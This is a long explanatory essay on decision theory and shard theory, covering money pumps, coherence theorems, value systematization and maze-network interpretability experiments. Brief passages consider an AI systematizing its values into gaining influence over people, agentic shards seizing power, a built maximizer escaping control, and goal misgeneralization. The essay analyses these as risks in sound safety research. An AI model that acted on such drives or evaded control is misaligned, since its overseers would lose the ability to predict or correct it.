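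An agent with context-dependent values could easily have such gaps. If the commuter accepted an exchange only when both of her values favored it, she would have a gap wherever they conflicted. But if she always followed the stronger value, or added the two together, she would have a complete ranking in each context.

Gaps also seem to expose an agent to a money pump. The owner prefers the egg (A) to the egg minus a dollar (A⁻), but has a gap between the album (B) and each of them. A trader offers B for A, and she may accept, since she doesn't prefer A. The trader then offers A⁻ for B, and she may accept that too. If she accepts both, she has her egg back but is a dollar poorer.

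However, her preferences don't force her to accept both offers. Thornley proposes that she never choose an option worse than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg, she will not accept the egg minus a dollar, so she keeps the album.

The rule makes her choices depend on her history. Someone who inherited the album could accept A⁻ for it, while someone who gave up the egg to get it could not, even though they have the same preferences and face the same offer. A utility function over histories still fits this behavior, but no utility function over eggs, albums and dollars represents the preferences behind it.

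Thornley also proves that the rule never requires an agent to act against a strict preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own later choices. Suppose an agent has turned down X and prefers Y to Z, but the rule forbids Y because X ≻ Y, which leaves only Z. By transitivity, X ≻ Z, so both remaining options are worse than X. But an agent with foresight would not have turned down X for a choice between two worse options.

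The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, whose 2022 book defends the axioms with money pumps, holds that the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. The owner can no longer get her original egg when the second offer comes, so on his view it should not matter that she once turned it down. From this and other principles he builds a pump that forces agents with gaps in their preferences into a loss. Thornley replies that an argument about future AI systems needs a different premise, that they will in fact ignore the options they turned down earlier, and a system that follows the rule does not ignore them. The exchange also matters for the other axioms, because Gustafsson's money pumps for them assume completeness.

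Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, had earlier suggested that agents with gaps should instead trade only for something they strictly prefer to what they have. The owner would then keep her egg and never lose a dollar. But as Thornley points out, she would also keep it if the trader was going to offer the egg plus a dollar for the album, and so miss out on the dollar. Thornley's own rule doesn't always prevent this either, because it forbids only options worse than one she has already turned down, and so allows her to keep the egg at the start. To be sure of getting the dollar, she would have to compare whole plans in advance.

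One commenter found completeness a reasonable requirement and challenged Thornley to describe a powerful and economically useful system that violates it. The request is fair, since showing that such a system could avoid exploitation does not show that anyone will build one. But the coherence argument was supposed to show that competent agents must maximize expected utility, and a counterexample to that claim only has to be possible.

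### A theorem about final states

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A simple toy coherence theorem*, proved a result that does not involve traders or money pumps. Their agent moves through a series of states. Its action at each step depends only on the time and its current state, and determines the next state without any chance. All value lies in the state at the final time T, and there is no reward along the way. The best value the agent can still reach from state S at time t is therefore

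V(S, t) = max V(S′, t + 1)

where the maximum is over every state S′ that it can reach from S in one step.

Suppose an agent can move to either A or B from each of two states, and it moves to A from one and to B from the other. This is what context-dependent preferences look like in the theorem's setting. Moving to A is optimal only if V(A) is at least as great as V(B), and moving to B only if V(B) is at least as great as V(A). So if the policy is optimal, V(A) and V(B) must be equal, and so must the values of the final states the agent reaches from A and from B.

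If a chain of these equalities links all the final states, the agent's policy is optimal only when every final state has the same value, and in that case any other policy would be optimal too. Otherwise, the policy is optimal for some assignment of values that are not all equal.

For example, the commuter may prefer to stay wherever she already is. Suppose she could travel between home and the office every hour, and all that matters is where she ends the day. Staying at home is optimal only if home is at least as good as the office, and staying at the office is optimal only if the office is at least as good as home. So if she prefers one place to the other, staying put in both cannot be optimal. She might have a good reason to stay put, such as a dislike of travel, but that is a preference about the path she takes during the day rather than where she ends it.

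Wentworth and Lorell exclude such preferences deliberately, since rewards for the earlier steps would allow constructions like Shah's. They think a claim about coherence has to specify what the utility function is about, and that such claims are most informative when the agent is trying to influence something far in the future. They compare this to electric fields. One can produce any field by placing charges in the right positions, but in a vacuum, away from the charges, only some fields are possible. Likewise, if a utility function fits an incoherent agent well, relatively short-range objectives must dominate the agent's behavior.

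This constrains context-dependent values, but less than it may seem to. Suppose the commuter stays wherever she is unless the building is on fire, in which case she always leaves. Her policy is optimal under a utility function that assigns 0 to ending the day in a burning building and 1 to every other outcome. She passes the test because one of her preferences holds everywhere, even though everything else she does depends on where she is.

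The theorem also has little bearing on agents that follow Thornley's rule. The agent in the theorem has no memory apart from its current state, so it cannot treat an inherited album differently from one it traded an egg for unless the state records the difference. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge their result is a toy. The proof no longer works if the agent is uncertain about its current state, and they regard memory as a natural addition to the model.

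A commenter on *A simple toy coherence theorem* objected, as Shah probably would, that the theorem may be correct about agents that assign utilities to outcomes but gives no reason to think a superintelligent system would be one of them.

### Whether avoiding exploitation is worth the cost

An agent that a trader could exploit might still have no good reason to change. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) concludes that advanced AI systems probably would not be immune to exploitation, because the drawbacks of full immunity outweigh its benefits.

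Bales first points out that there is no money pump for continuity, the axiom that no outcome is too terrible to risk at a small enough probability. Someone who violates it might pay a penny to avoid a chance of disaster, whether that chance is 1 percent or one in a trillion. This may be strange, but the penny buys a lower risk, so paying it is not a guaranteed loss.

The other axioms have better support, but following them gives an agent only limited protection. A money pump that nobody uses costs the agent nothing. To use one, a trader has to know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them, and have the goods to trade. A trader who wants the agent's money could also lie to it or threaten it, and those methods work on utility maximizers too. Effort spent removing every inconsistency could instead go into making the system better at something else, such as understanding the stock market.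 Calculating expected utilities exactly can also require an impossible amount of computation if the system describes the world in enough detail.

Company boards are a good example of agents that live with inconsistent preferences. Suppose three directors have the following rankings:

- Alice: Z, X, Y
- Bob: X, Y, Z
- Carol: Y, Z, X

By majority vote, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Each director ranks the options consistently, but the board's preferences form a cycle like the fruit trader's. Companies face strong competition, and many of their boards still decide by majority vote. Bales infers that either the cycles rarely do much damage or the benefits of voting outweigh the damage. The same could be true of an agent with several context-dependent values.

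Omohundro's taxi passenger shows that an agent can lose money without meeting anyone who wants to exploit it. Bales grants this, but thinks it supports immunity only to the losses that ordinary events are likely to cause. He concludes that advanced systems will probably come closer to maximizing expected utility in situations they often encounter, especially where exploitation is a serious risk, but may remain inconsistent elsewhere. Unlike Thornley, he suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to model how advanced systems behave, though he does not argue the point in detail.

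### Which context-dependent agents are exploitable

A trader can money-pump an agent with context-dependent values if the agent can trade the same lasting item in different contexts, its preferences about that item reverse between them, and it cares about neither the contexts nor the trades themselves. The agent must also neither look ahead nor take account of what it has already given up. If any of these conditions does not hold, the agent can avoid the loss.

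Program B can learn preferences that form a cycle: juice over milk at home, water over juice at school, and milk over water at the park. If the child finishes each drink on the spot, nobody can exploit the program, because every choice is between new drinks. But the child might instead carry one unopened carton all day, with the program paying a penny to exchange it whenever it prefers another drink. The program then exchanges milk for juice at home, juice for water at school, and water for milk at the park. The child comes home with milk again and three cents less. If only the drink and the money matter to the program, it has lost three cents for nothing.

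Anna and Ben differ in the same way. Both have ordered coffee for a picnic on Saturday. At home Ben wants tea, so he pays a penny to change his order. In the office corridor he smells coffee and pays another penny to change it back. He is two cents poorer and will get the drink he originally ordered. Anna keeps her order because her preference depends on where she will have the drink, and the picnic is in the same place wherever she orders from.

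Ben could avoid the loss by looking ahead. If he knows at home that he will change the order back at work, he can leave it alone and save both pennies. He could also follow Thornley's rule. Because he had already turned down the coffee at no extra charge, he would refuse to pay two cents in all for it, and would drink tea on Saturday. But he would then be acting against his preference, since he wants the coffee when he is standing in the corridor. The owner of the egg did not have this problem, because she had no preference between the album and the egg minus a dollar.

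## Whether agents with context-dependent values become utility maximizers

Ben loses his pennies because he wants a different drink each time he thinks about the same order. He could plan around this every week, or he could decide on a fixed value for each drink. If agents like Ben tend to fix their values as they become more capable, context-dependent values are a real but temporary alternative to a utility function. AI Impacts adds that an agent that revises its preferences this way will often behave differently afterward, so the change would be more than a new description of the same choices.

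### Dogs and diamonds

In a 2024 comment on Turner's essay *Dreams of AI alignment*, Wei Dai asked whether an agent made of shards would eventually become something like an expected utility maximizer. Its shards might agree on a utility function as a compromise, or one shard or coalition might overpower the rest.

Turner agreed that many such agents would become utility maximizers, but he called this "a somewhat mild statement". His example is an agent that looks for dogs to care for in some situations and for diamonds in others. While it is working, the part of it that cares about dogs (its dog-shard) sometimes makes it daydream about them. The agent then does worse overall and ends up with fewer diamonds and fewer dogs. Both shards would get more of what they steer toward if the daydreaming stopped, so an agent with enough time and the ability to change itself will stop it.

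Turner thinks of utility as a yardstick that the agent makes for its own use, so the agent would choose its utility function according to the values it already has. It would reject a function if it could foresee bad results, such as one best satisfied by filling half the universe with "dog-squiggles" and half with "diamond-squiggles", tiny objects that only technically count as dogs and diamonds. Turner also doubts that the agent would use much computation on strange situations it never expects to meet, because it gains most from being consistent in the situations it will face.

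Wei Dai's best guess was that the end state is explicit maximization of a utility function that fully represents both values. Such a function would guarantee that the shards never get in each other's way again, even in unforeseen situations, and would make it easy for the agent to merge with similar agents. Another reason he had given earlier was that expected utility maximization is the only kind of motivation he knew of that comes close to reflective stability. An agent is reflectively stable if it would choose to keep its motivations after thinking them over. He left open that someone might discover another kind.

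He also listed ways in which the choice could go wrong. The individual shards may not be very smart and could pick a bad utility function. They could pick one that suits the AI but not people, whose values may differ from the AI's in content or relative strength. Competition could also push the agent to become more of an optimizer before it is ready, or to build other AI that is more competitive and riskier. The veto that Turner describes works only against results that the shards foresee, dislike and are free to refuse, so it doesn't cover any of these cases.

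### What the inconsistency costs

Suppose the agent spends diamonds on taking in stray dogs, and is willing to spend more on a dog when it is in town than when it is in the country. At the margin, it pays 3 diamonds for a dog in town and 1 diamond for a dog in the country. It could take in one dog fewer in town and one more in the country:

| Change | Dogs | Diamonds |
|---|---|---|
| One dog fewer in town | −1 | +3 |
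| One dog more in the country | +1 | −1 |
| Total | 0 | +2 |

The agent has as many dogs as before and two more diamonds, which is an improvement by both the values it has in town and those it has in the country. Like Omohundro's taxi passenger, it had been losing those two diamonds even though no trader was involved.

The waste grows if the agent does this on a larger scale. Suppose the nth dog in either place costs n/100 diamonds, because the agent takes in the easiest dogs first. It stops in each place when the next dog would cost more than it is willing to pay, so it ends up with 300 dogs in town and 100 in the country, for 502 diamonds in all. With 200 in each place, it would have the same 400 dogs for 402 diamonds. It could also have 447 dogs for just under 502 diamonds.

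This calculation assumes that only the total numbers of dogs and diamonds matter to the agent, and that it can move its purchases between town and country. If the agent wants dogs in town because it lives there and likes their company, a dog in the country is no substitute, and paying more in town isn't wasteful. And if the diamonds it has in town can't be used in the country, it can't move its purchases there.

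Finding the swaps may also take effort. The first saves 1.99 diamonds, but the hundredth saves only 0.01. If the agent values the effort of finding each swap at half a diamond, it should stop after 75. By then it has saved almost 94 of the possible 100 diamonds, before subtracting the value of that effort, and it will still pay up to 2.25 diamonds for a dog in town but refuse to pay 1.76 in the country. An agent can therefore have good reason to remain somewhat inconsistent, as Turner suggests.

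Wei Dai could answer that the agent can adopt a single price of 2 diamonds everywhere, a simpler rule than its old one, instead of working out the swaps one at a time. This works well for dogs because the agent can easily see that it is buying the same thing in both places. It would be harder for an agent that is too deferential to doctors and too blunt with friends, since it would first have to learn whether those two habits have anything in common to trade.

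### When a compromise is a weighted sum

Avoiding waste doesn't tell the agent which single price to adopt. Let T be the agent's score for an outcome by its town values, and R its score by its country values, where "diamonds" means the diamonds it has left:

T = 3·dogs + diamonds

R = dogs + diamonds

If the agent gives T a weight of w and R a weight of 1 − w, it maximizes

w·T + (1 − w)·R = (1 + 2w)·dogs + diamonds

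so it pays up to 1 + 2w diamonds for a dog in either place. With w = 0.5 the price is 2, which gives the agent 400 dogs. With w = 0.62 the price is 2.24, which gives it 448. At the extremes, it follows its country values everywhere and takes in 200 dogs, or follows its town values everywhere and takes in 600. None of these agents wastes anything.

The same holds for any number of values under certain conditions. Suppose an agent has the values V₁, …, Vₙ, and each of them gives an expected score to every policy the agent could adopt. A policy is efficient if no available policy does better on one value without doing worse on another. An efficient policy then maximizes a weighted sum of the values, for the following reasons:

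1. Treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are its scores on the n values. If the agent can choose between policies at random, every point on the line between two available points is also available. The available points therefore form a convex set, meaning one without dents or holes.
2. Take an efficient policy. The points that beat it on every value form another convex set, and none of them is available.
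3. A flat surface can always separate two convex sets that don't overlap. For two values, this surface is a straight line. In general, mathematicians call it a hyperplane, and here it is a supporting hyperplane because it touches the available set at the efficient policy.
4. The equation of the surface is w₁V₁ + … + wₙVₙ = c. No available policy lies beyond it, so none has a higher weighted sum than the efficient one. The weights can't be negative, because improving every score always leads to the far side of the surface.

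Conversely, if every weight is positive, any policy that maximizes the weighted sum is efficient, because improving on one value without doing worse on any other would raise the sum.

The assumption that the agent can choose at random matters. Suppose there are only three policies, with scores for dogs and diamonds of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). If the agent can't randomize, the third policy is efficient, but no weights give it the highest weighted sum. If the weights add up to 1, its sum is always 4, and at least one of the other two has a sum of 5 or more. If the agent can toss a coin between the first two, it gets an average of 5 on each value, so the third policy is no longer efficient. But an agent that chooses only once, and wants to be sure of getting both dogs and diamonds, may still prefer (4, 4), in which case it would not be maximizing a weighted sum of these scores.

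The values also have to rely on the same beliefs. If one shard used a high probability of a flood and another used a low one, an efficient compromise would maximize a weighted sum of two expectations based on different probabilities. There might be no single utility function over dogs and diamonds alone that fits this compromise. Shard theorists expect shards to share one model of the world, which makes this condition easier to meet.

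The economist John Harsanyi proved a related theorem in 1955. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies it to an AI that combines the utility functions of several people, as in Yudkowsky's proposal of "coherent extrapolated volition". If the people and the AI all satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and the AI never goes against a preference that everyone shares, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. The essay defends the axioms as widely accepted requirements of rationality. But the theorem assumes that the combined agent satisfies them, so it can't show that a collection of shards will turn into such an agent.

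Neither result determines the weights. They depend partly on the choice of units, since counting diamonds by the dozen would change the numbers. Otherwise, they depend on how the values reached an agreement, including how strong each value was at the time and what it could have obtained without an agreement. The weights stay constant only if the agent stops learning, and in shard theory each reinforcement event can strengthen or weaken a shard.

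The theorem implies that any efficient compromise can be described as maximizing a weighted sum, but an agent with good enough habits in each context could reach such a compromise without computing the sum. Wei Dai expects the agent to build an internal utility function as well. Showing this requires a further argument, such as his point that a general rule covers situations for which the agent has no habits.

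### Merging values into simpler ones

A weighted sum still includes every value that has a positive weight. In *Value Formation* (2022), Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk, described a more drastic change. The agent in this model starts with many heuristics that recommend certain actions in certain situations, and training then gives it a general ability to search for plans. The agent observes its own heuristics, works out what each tends to achieve, and treats those results as goals. It then combines these goals into fewer, more abstract ones, a process Ruthenis calls value compilation.

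If two goals usually serve the same further result, the agent adopts that result as its goal and drops the original two. For example, a vain man who grew up with expensive cars and silk pillows may conclude that he really values high status, and would then gladly trade both for yachts and champagne. If two goals have nothing in common, such as a taste in fruit and an opinion about the Oxford comma, the agent keeps both. If two goals conflict, the agent can break one of them down into the results it serves and look for another way to get them. Someone who wants both to smoke and to stay healthy may realize that they smoke to relax and feel cool, and that a sufficiently stylish fidget toy does both.

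Ruthenis gave several reasons to expect compilation. An agent whose heuristics take turns controlling its plans will undo its own work. Going through a long list of rules before every decision is slow. Abstract goals also apply in more places. A utilitarian could still make moral judgments in an alien civilization, where someone who knows only the norms of one small culture would be lost.

The same heuristics can lead to different final values, depending on the order of events. Suppose someone likes pictures of spiders and facts about spiders, but wants to run away from real ones. If few spiders live near them, they may conclude that they like spiders. If they then move somewhere with many, they may decide that they like spiders from a distance. Had they met real spiders all along, they might have concluded that spiders are neat but frightening. Ruthenis warns that for an AI system, only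 some of the possible final values might be safe for people. Compilation may also stop early, leaving a few values instead of one.

Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) describes a similar process, in which an agent learns to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. He compares it to physicists learning to see Newtonian mechanics as a special case of relativity. His clearest example is utilitarianism, which replaces many moral intuitions with the single aim of maximizing welfare. An AI system that valued appearing trustworthy and forming emotional connections with people might systematize both into the broader goal of gaining influence over people.

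Ngo is sympathetic to shard theory, but thinks its proponents overlook how much this process could change an agent. Someone who values honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian, conclude that honesty matters only for its effects, and start lying whenever it is useful. But simplicity competes with what Ngo calls conservatism, the preservation of existing values. People rarely feel any need to systematize their taste in food, for example. He suspects that AI systems will systematize less than people do, because human brains have less capacity and less data, and so need simplicity more.

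The agent with dogs and diamonds could change as the vain man did. If the dogs have pedigrees, it might conclude that it had wanted status all along and sell them to buy a yacht. It would then be maximizing a utility function, but one that doesn't value dogs or diamonds for their own sake.

Ruthenis later gave up the compilation model and explained why in a comment on Ngo's essay. If an agent cares about X, Y and Z, it has no reason to rewrite itself to care about W just because W tends to produce them. It may use W as a shortcut, but it will keep checking that W still leads to X, Y and Z. Ruthenis thinks people do change in this way, but by mistake. Someone who likes Alice and Bob finds it convenient to think of this as liking people in general, and over time forgets that this began as a shortcut.

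Ngo replied that the old values are often too vague to preserve. A person with two moral rules may have no procedure for cases where the rules conflict, and a capable mind will try to correct the parts of its thinking that don't make sense. One commenter asked why this needs correcting, since people often just follow whichever value feels stronger at the moment. Another suggested that the person could add special cases, such as "in this situation, the first rule wins". Chess experts learn in a similar way, adding finer distinctions and more exceptions to their rules as they improve. Ngo argues well that a capable agent needs some way to settle conflicts, but that doesn't mean the method will be simple. If the agent settles them by adding exceptions, thinking about its values will make them more dependent on context.

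### Which values take part in the choice

Turner replies to such stories that the dog-shard would oppose a utility function that led to selling the dogs. He had already made a similar argument about diamonds alone. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) tells a story in which fairly simple training produces an AI system that makes lots of diamonds, though perhaps not as many as possible. In one step, the "values handshake", the system's shards agree on a utility function that they will all keep.

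Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, answered him in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*. Soares expects the training to produce many goals besides diamonds, such as glittering things or being near a diamond, and thinks the outcome depends heavily on how the system resolves conflicts among them. For example, most people probably couldn't bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand people one by one, but they could drop a nuclear bomb. On reflection, they might decide to care more about people they can't see, or less about people they can.

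Turner replied that if the system has a strong diamond-shard when it chooses a utility function, that shard will block any that doesn't lead to diamonds. He expects shards to gain by dividing resources between them, much as people gain from trade. One kind of comet might be better for making staples and another for making diamonds, so dividing the comets by kind could produce more staples and more diamonds than if the two shards competed for every comet.

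However, another commenter doubted that every shard would influence the final utility function. In their view, it would mostly reflect the one or few shards most closely tied to the system's reflective thinking, such as a shard for doing science or for seeking power. For example, a person who wants ice cream when they see it may not believe that eating it is valuable in itself, and may regard the urge as a nuisance to plan around.

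Context-dependence creates a serious problem for Turner's veto, because choosing a utility function is itself a context in which some of the agent's values may be weak or absent. If the dog-shard is active only near dogs, and the agent thinks about its future in a quiet office, dogs may get a weight close to 0. The outcome would still be efficient by the values active at the time. Turner granted much of this when he wrote that a shard seems to need broad activation, including during reflection, to survive. One commenter proposed treating reflection as another training context and rewarding the system when it concludes there that it wants more diamonds. The need for this depends on how much of what the system learned in other contexts carries over to reflection.

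### Agents that only stop working against themselves

DragonGod's *Contra “Strong Coherence”* denies that this process leads to maximization. It defines a strongly coherent agent as one that approximately maximizes the expected value of a single fixed utility function over states of the world. No known animal does this, and DragonGod asks why evolution didn't produce such animals if maximizing would have served them better.

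One reply to the essay sketches a middle position, in which agents become more coherent when their shards stop interfering with their own and one another's targets. These agents resolve the conflicts they notice, at least over things they currently care about a lot. But they don't become utility maximizers in every respect, because that would require changes to themselves that their present preferences oppose. Such an agent would stop daydreaming at work and pay the same price for dogs everywhere, but leave its other values unchanged.

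If the agent removed every inefficiency and the conditions of the weighted-sum theorem held, its policy would maximize some weighted sum, whether or not it wanted to become a maximizer. The middle position is therefore distinct only if some conflicts remain because fixing them would take too much effort, if the conditions fail, or if the agent also cares about things other than totals. In the last case, a utility function may still fit, but it would be a complicated one over histories rather than the function over states in DragonGod's definition.

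DragonGod said they would refuse a pill that turned them into an expected utility maximizer with a simple utility function, and asked one critic whether they would take it. Most people would probably refuse too, but largely because the function is simple. It would leave out most of what they care about, which is just the case where Turner expects agents to object because of their existing values. Wei Dai has in mind a function that represents all of a person's values, and it is less obvious why anyone should refuse that.

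Another critic objected that animals are poor evidence because they can't rewrite themselves, whereas a superintelligent system could examine its messy context-dependent influences and refine them into something more like a utility function to get more of what it wants. DragonGod replied that this assumes what it needs to prove, namely that strong coherence is best and that an agent with changeable values would want fixed ones. Animals show that selection can produce very capable agents without a single fixed goal, but they are much weaker evidence about what an agent would do if it could edit itself.

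The same critic pointed out that coherence comes in degrees. Full coherence would take an impossible amount of computation, so even a superintelligent system would look exploitable to an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. People might never be able to tell such a system from a fully coherent one.

### Building a maximizer instead

An agent could also keep its own values and build a separate system that maximizes a utility function. A commenter raised this objection to DragonGod's argument and noted that people are already building AI systems with novel designs. The argument is reassuring only if agents with context-dependent values would also never build a maximizer, which is a much stronger claim.

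DragonGod replied that nobody knows how to design a sophisticated intelligent system directly, so we can produce one only by a search process such as training, and that such processes don't yield utility maximizers. The commenter answered that one can always put a capable mind inside a loop that generates plans, scores them and carries out the best. The commenter granted that this would be inefficient at first, but argued that determined people or AI systems could improve it. DragonGod's reply describes current methods, so it is weak evidence about what later, more capable designers could do.

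It may also be a bad idea for agents with context-dependent values to try to become utility maximizers. A commenter on DragonGod's follow-up, *Is "Strong Coherence" Anti-Natural?*, agreed that it might be terrible for agents with changeable values to become or build strong optimizers, but argued that they might do so anyway and perish as a result. Wei Dai suggests that people might do this because they want to hand over their thinking to something faster and more reliable than a brain, and because competitors may force them to do it before they are ready.

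The agent with dogs and diamonds might likewise build a mining machine that maximizes diamonds. The agent's own values would still depend on context, so this wouldn't show that such values are temporary. But if the machine escaped the agent's control, knowing the agent's values would be little help in predicting what happened to the dogs.

### Agents that reason in text

*What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* asks how shard theory has held up now that many AI agents write out their reasoning before they act. One respondent says that it describes the decisions of current language models fairly well, because they are not maximizers and don't treat reward as their goal. But the respondent expects more intelligence and reflection to change both by default, and thinks shard theory will be useful only until then.

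The person who asked the question was unsure whether this counts against shard theory. A well-known list of the theory's main claims includes the prediction that "agentic shards", those that plan, will seize power. If a few of these shards took control of an agent, shard theory might have predicted the change, but it is unclear whether the theory would still describe the agent afterward.

An agent that reasons in text can compare its values more easily. It might read in its own notes that it has been paying 3 diamonds for a dog in town and 1 in the country, and decide on a single price. But its network stays the same unless further training changes it. Once the notes are gone, the agent may go back to its old prices, so it can resolve the same conflict many times without becoming more consistent.

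For this reason, some people look for coherence in the whole process, which includes the model and its notes, tools, instructions and checks. A project that takes weeks succeeds only if thousands of actions serve the same end, so developers will favor processes that keep pursuing that end. The network inside could still be a messy collection of heuristics learned long before it could reflect on them. Wei Dai makes the related point about safety that even if no AI system is a goal-directed optimizer, a larger system of people and AI might be one.

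Suppose two copies of the same model pay diamonds to take in dogs, one in town and one in the country, and a small program limits both to 2 diamonds per dog. If they keep to the limit, the process as a whole wastes nothing, and its utility function is in the program's code. The model still has its context-dependent values, so without the program the copy in town would go back to paying 3 diamonds.

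## What experiments on small networks and brains show

In 2023, Turner's team looked for context-dependent values inside a network that steers a mouse through mazes. The AI researcher Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained fifteen such networks to reach a piece of cheese. When they trained the one that Turner's team studied most closely, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right, so going to the cheese almost always meant going to the corner. The network learned to reach the cheese in nearly every maze. When the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner.

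The network had 3.5 million parameters, which was small even in 2023. At every step it received a picture of the whole maze and produced a probability for each move. It had no memory of earlier steps.

### When the mouse goes to the cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, ran the network in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 in which it had to choose. Each of these has a fork where the path to the cheese and the path to the top-right corner separate. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them, so someone who always predicts "cheese" will be right that often. A statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4 percent of the time. The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese if

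- the cheese was far from the top-right corner in a straight line,
- the walk from the fork to the cheese was long, or
- the cheese was far from the fork in a straight line.

The effect of the walk is what we would expect from a utility maximizer that discounts later rewards. If each step reduces the value of the cheese by 5 percent, cheese ten steps away is worth 60 percent of its full value, and cheese twenty steps away 36 percent. But such an agent would care only about the length of the walk, so it wouldn't matter that the cheese is three squares away on the other side of a wall.

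Turner had used shard theory to predict that straight-line distance would matter as well. According to the team's first report, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, this was the only behavioral test he proposed before the project began. He expected the network to be more likely to go to cheese that looked close, because training had reinforced moves toward such cheese.

He deserves some credit for this, but the effect is not very stable. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, the model predicted just as well without the straight-line distance from the fork. Mini and colleagues also checked thirteen of the networks, which had been trained with the cheese appearing in areas of different sizes. The distance had the predicted effect in nine, no effect in three, and the opposite effect in one, though each test used only about 550 mazes.

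The cheese's distance from the corner had the same effect in all thirteen networks and was the most useful of the three distances for prediction. This effect is hard to explain by discounting alone, because moving the cheese closer to the corner doesn't necessarily shorten the walk from the fork. Shard theorists can readily explain it by saying that cheese near the corner most resembles the cheese the network was rewarded for reaching.

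### Redirecting the mouse

About halfway through, the network has 128 channels. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of numbers, called activations, that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. In eleven of these channels, the high values visibly follow the cheese when someone moves it.

To find out whether the channels affect the mouse's choices, Mini and colleagues replaced the channels' activations with those from a different maze. The most likely move at the fork changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, but in only 11 percent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behavior mainly, but not entirely, through the position of the cheese, since otherwise the 11 percent would have been close to zero.

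The team then set a single activation out of 32,768, at one point in channel 55, to +5.5. The mouse often went toward the matching part of the maze, as if the cheese were there. This worked best for places near the route to the top-right corner. Elsewhere the mouse often ignored the edit, much as it sometimes ignores real cheese.

The score for how well an edit steers the mouse to a target square is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct path there. In 13-by-13 mazes, editing channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all eleven channels gave 0.695. The score is an average per move rather than a success rate. If the score for a square ten steps away is 0.7, the mouse has only a 3 percent chance (0.7¹⁰) of going there without a wrong move, though it may still arrive after a detour. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either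 edit, so the network must also have other ways of tracking cheese.

The team also ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, and called the difference between the two sets of activations the "cheese vector". When they subtracted this vector at every step, the mouse became much less likely to turn toward the cheese at the fork, but adding the vector did nothing.

Turner made a "top-right vector" in a similar way, by comparing a maze with a copy in which a path led to the top-right corner. Adding this vector drew the mouse to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. Combining the two edits made the mouse ignore the cheese and go to the corner. The cheese vector worked in nearly all the other networks that ever went out of their way for cheese.

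The two edits can be combined, so the network's attraction to the cheese and its attraction to the corner seem at least partly separate. However, the cheese vector may work by changing what the network perceives. Subtracting it usually had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same place. An agent with a single utility function would also ignore cheese it couldn't see.

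A reader of the first report asked why channel 55 should count as part of a motivation and not simply as a belief about where the cheese is. Turner answered that any motivation must be made of simple mechanical parts, and that a signal for the location of the cheese can be one of them. That is true, but moving the signal doesn't show how much the cheese is worth to the network, or whether it is worth more in some places than in others. Channel 42, which also tracks the cheese, is better evidence for separate influences because editing it affected the mouse only in certain parts of the maze.

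### Whether the network has one objective

A later study, *Exploring Shard-like Behavior*, found that in mazes without inner walls, cheese influenced the mouse's moves only when it was nearby. The effect of cheese on the network's later layers was mostly gone about four squares away along the diagonal. Yet a simple classifier could tell from the activations in most layers whether the maze contained cheese, wherever the mouse was. This makes it unlikely that the network has a constant preference for cheese and just fails to detect it when it is far away.

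Discounting could explain this if the mouse had somewhere better to go. But in the middle of an empty maze, it showed no clear preference for any direction. An agent that wants cheese everywhere and has nothing else to do should go and get it. This resembles Turner's example of an agent that values diamonds but doesn't spend a free afternoon looking for them. However, the network wasn't trained on mazes without walls, so the lack of preference may only reflect an unfamiliar situation.

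Turner's team suggested a more complicated single objective. Suppose the mouse gains more each turn the closer it is to the corner, and gains a fixed amount when it is on the cheese's square. Suppose it also discounts the future and doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the game. Cheese near the corner would then be especially attractive, because the mouse would expect to keep gaining from both. The team doubted that this would fit the data in detail, but thought it deserved a fair test.

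They also acknowledged that choices at a single fork can't distinguish a network whose priorities change as the mouse moves from one with a fixed but peculiar utility function, since both can make the same choice there. Telling them apart would require comparing choices at several points in the same maze. The team suspected that a description in terms of shards would be shorter even if a fixed utility function did fit, but they didn't measure the length of either description.

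In the comments on the team's statistical analysis, one reader predicted that the shard description would lose its advantage as networks improved. The reader thought the mouse went to the corner only because its training had been narrow, and that it would almost always find the cheese if the cheese had also appeared at the bottom right during training. The reader offered an even bet that DreamerV3, a learning algorithm that builds a model of its environment, would produce an agent that reached the cheese more than 90 percent of the time.

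Turner replied that the network was strong enough for the task, since a version with a quarter as many channels per layer had also learned to reach the cheese every time in training. Even a network trained with cheese anywhere in a 15-by-15 area sometimes went to the corner. He said he would be somewhat surprised if DreamerV3 exceeded 90 percent, and very surprised if it exceeded 99. But he agreed that placing the cheese in 25 random squares during training might well produce an attraction to cheese that was active everywhere.

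Turner also thought the reader was conflating choosing actions for their predicted consequences with searching for whatever best serves one objective that stays fixed across situations. He wrote that an agent made of shards can do the first without the second.

### Later work on game-playing networks

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained new networks on similar mazes to test how much variety in training the mouse needs to learn to look for cheese. They changed how often the cheese was away from the corner. With standard training, the mouse kept going to the corner until about 10 percent of the training mazes had cheese elsewhere.

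Going to the corner is nearly optimal when the cheese is rarely anywhere else. Suppose the best possible score in each maze is 1 and the worst is 0. If the cheese is away from the corner in one maze out of a hundred, a mouse that ignores it loses at most 0.01 on average, so training has little to correct. Methods that look for mazes where the network falls far short of the best possible score, and train on those more often, did better. With these methods, it was enough for 1 percent of mazes to have the cheese away from the corner. Some networks ended up in between, reaching the cheese in some positions but not in others.

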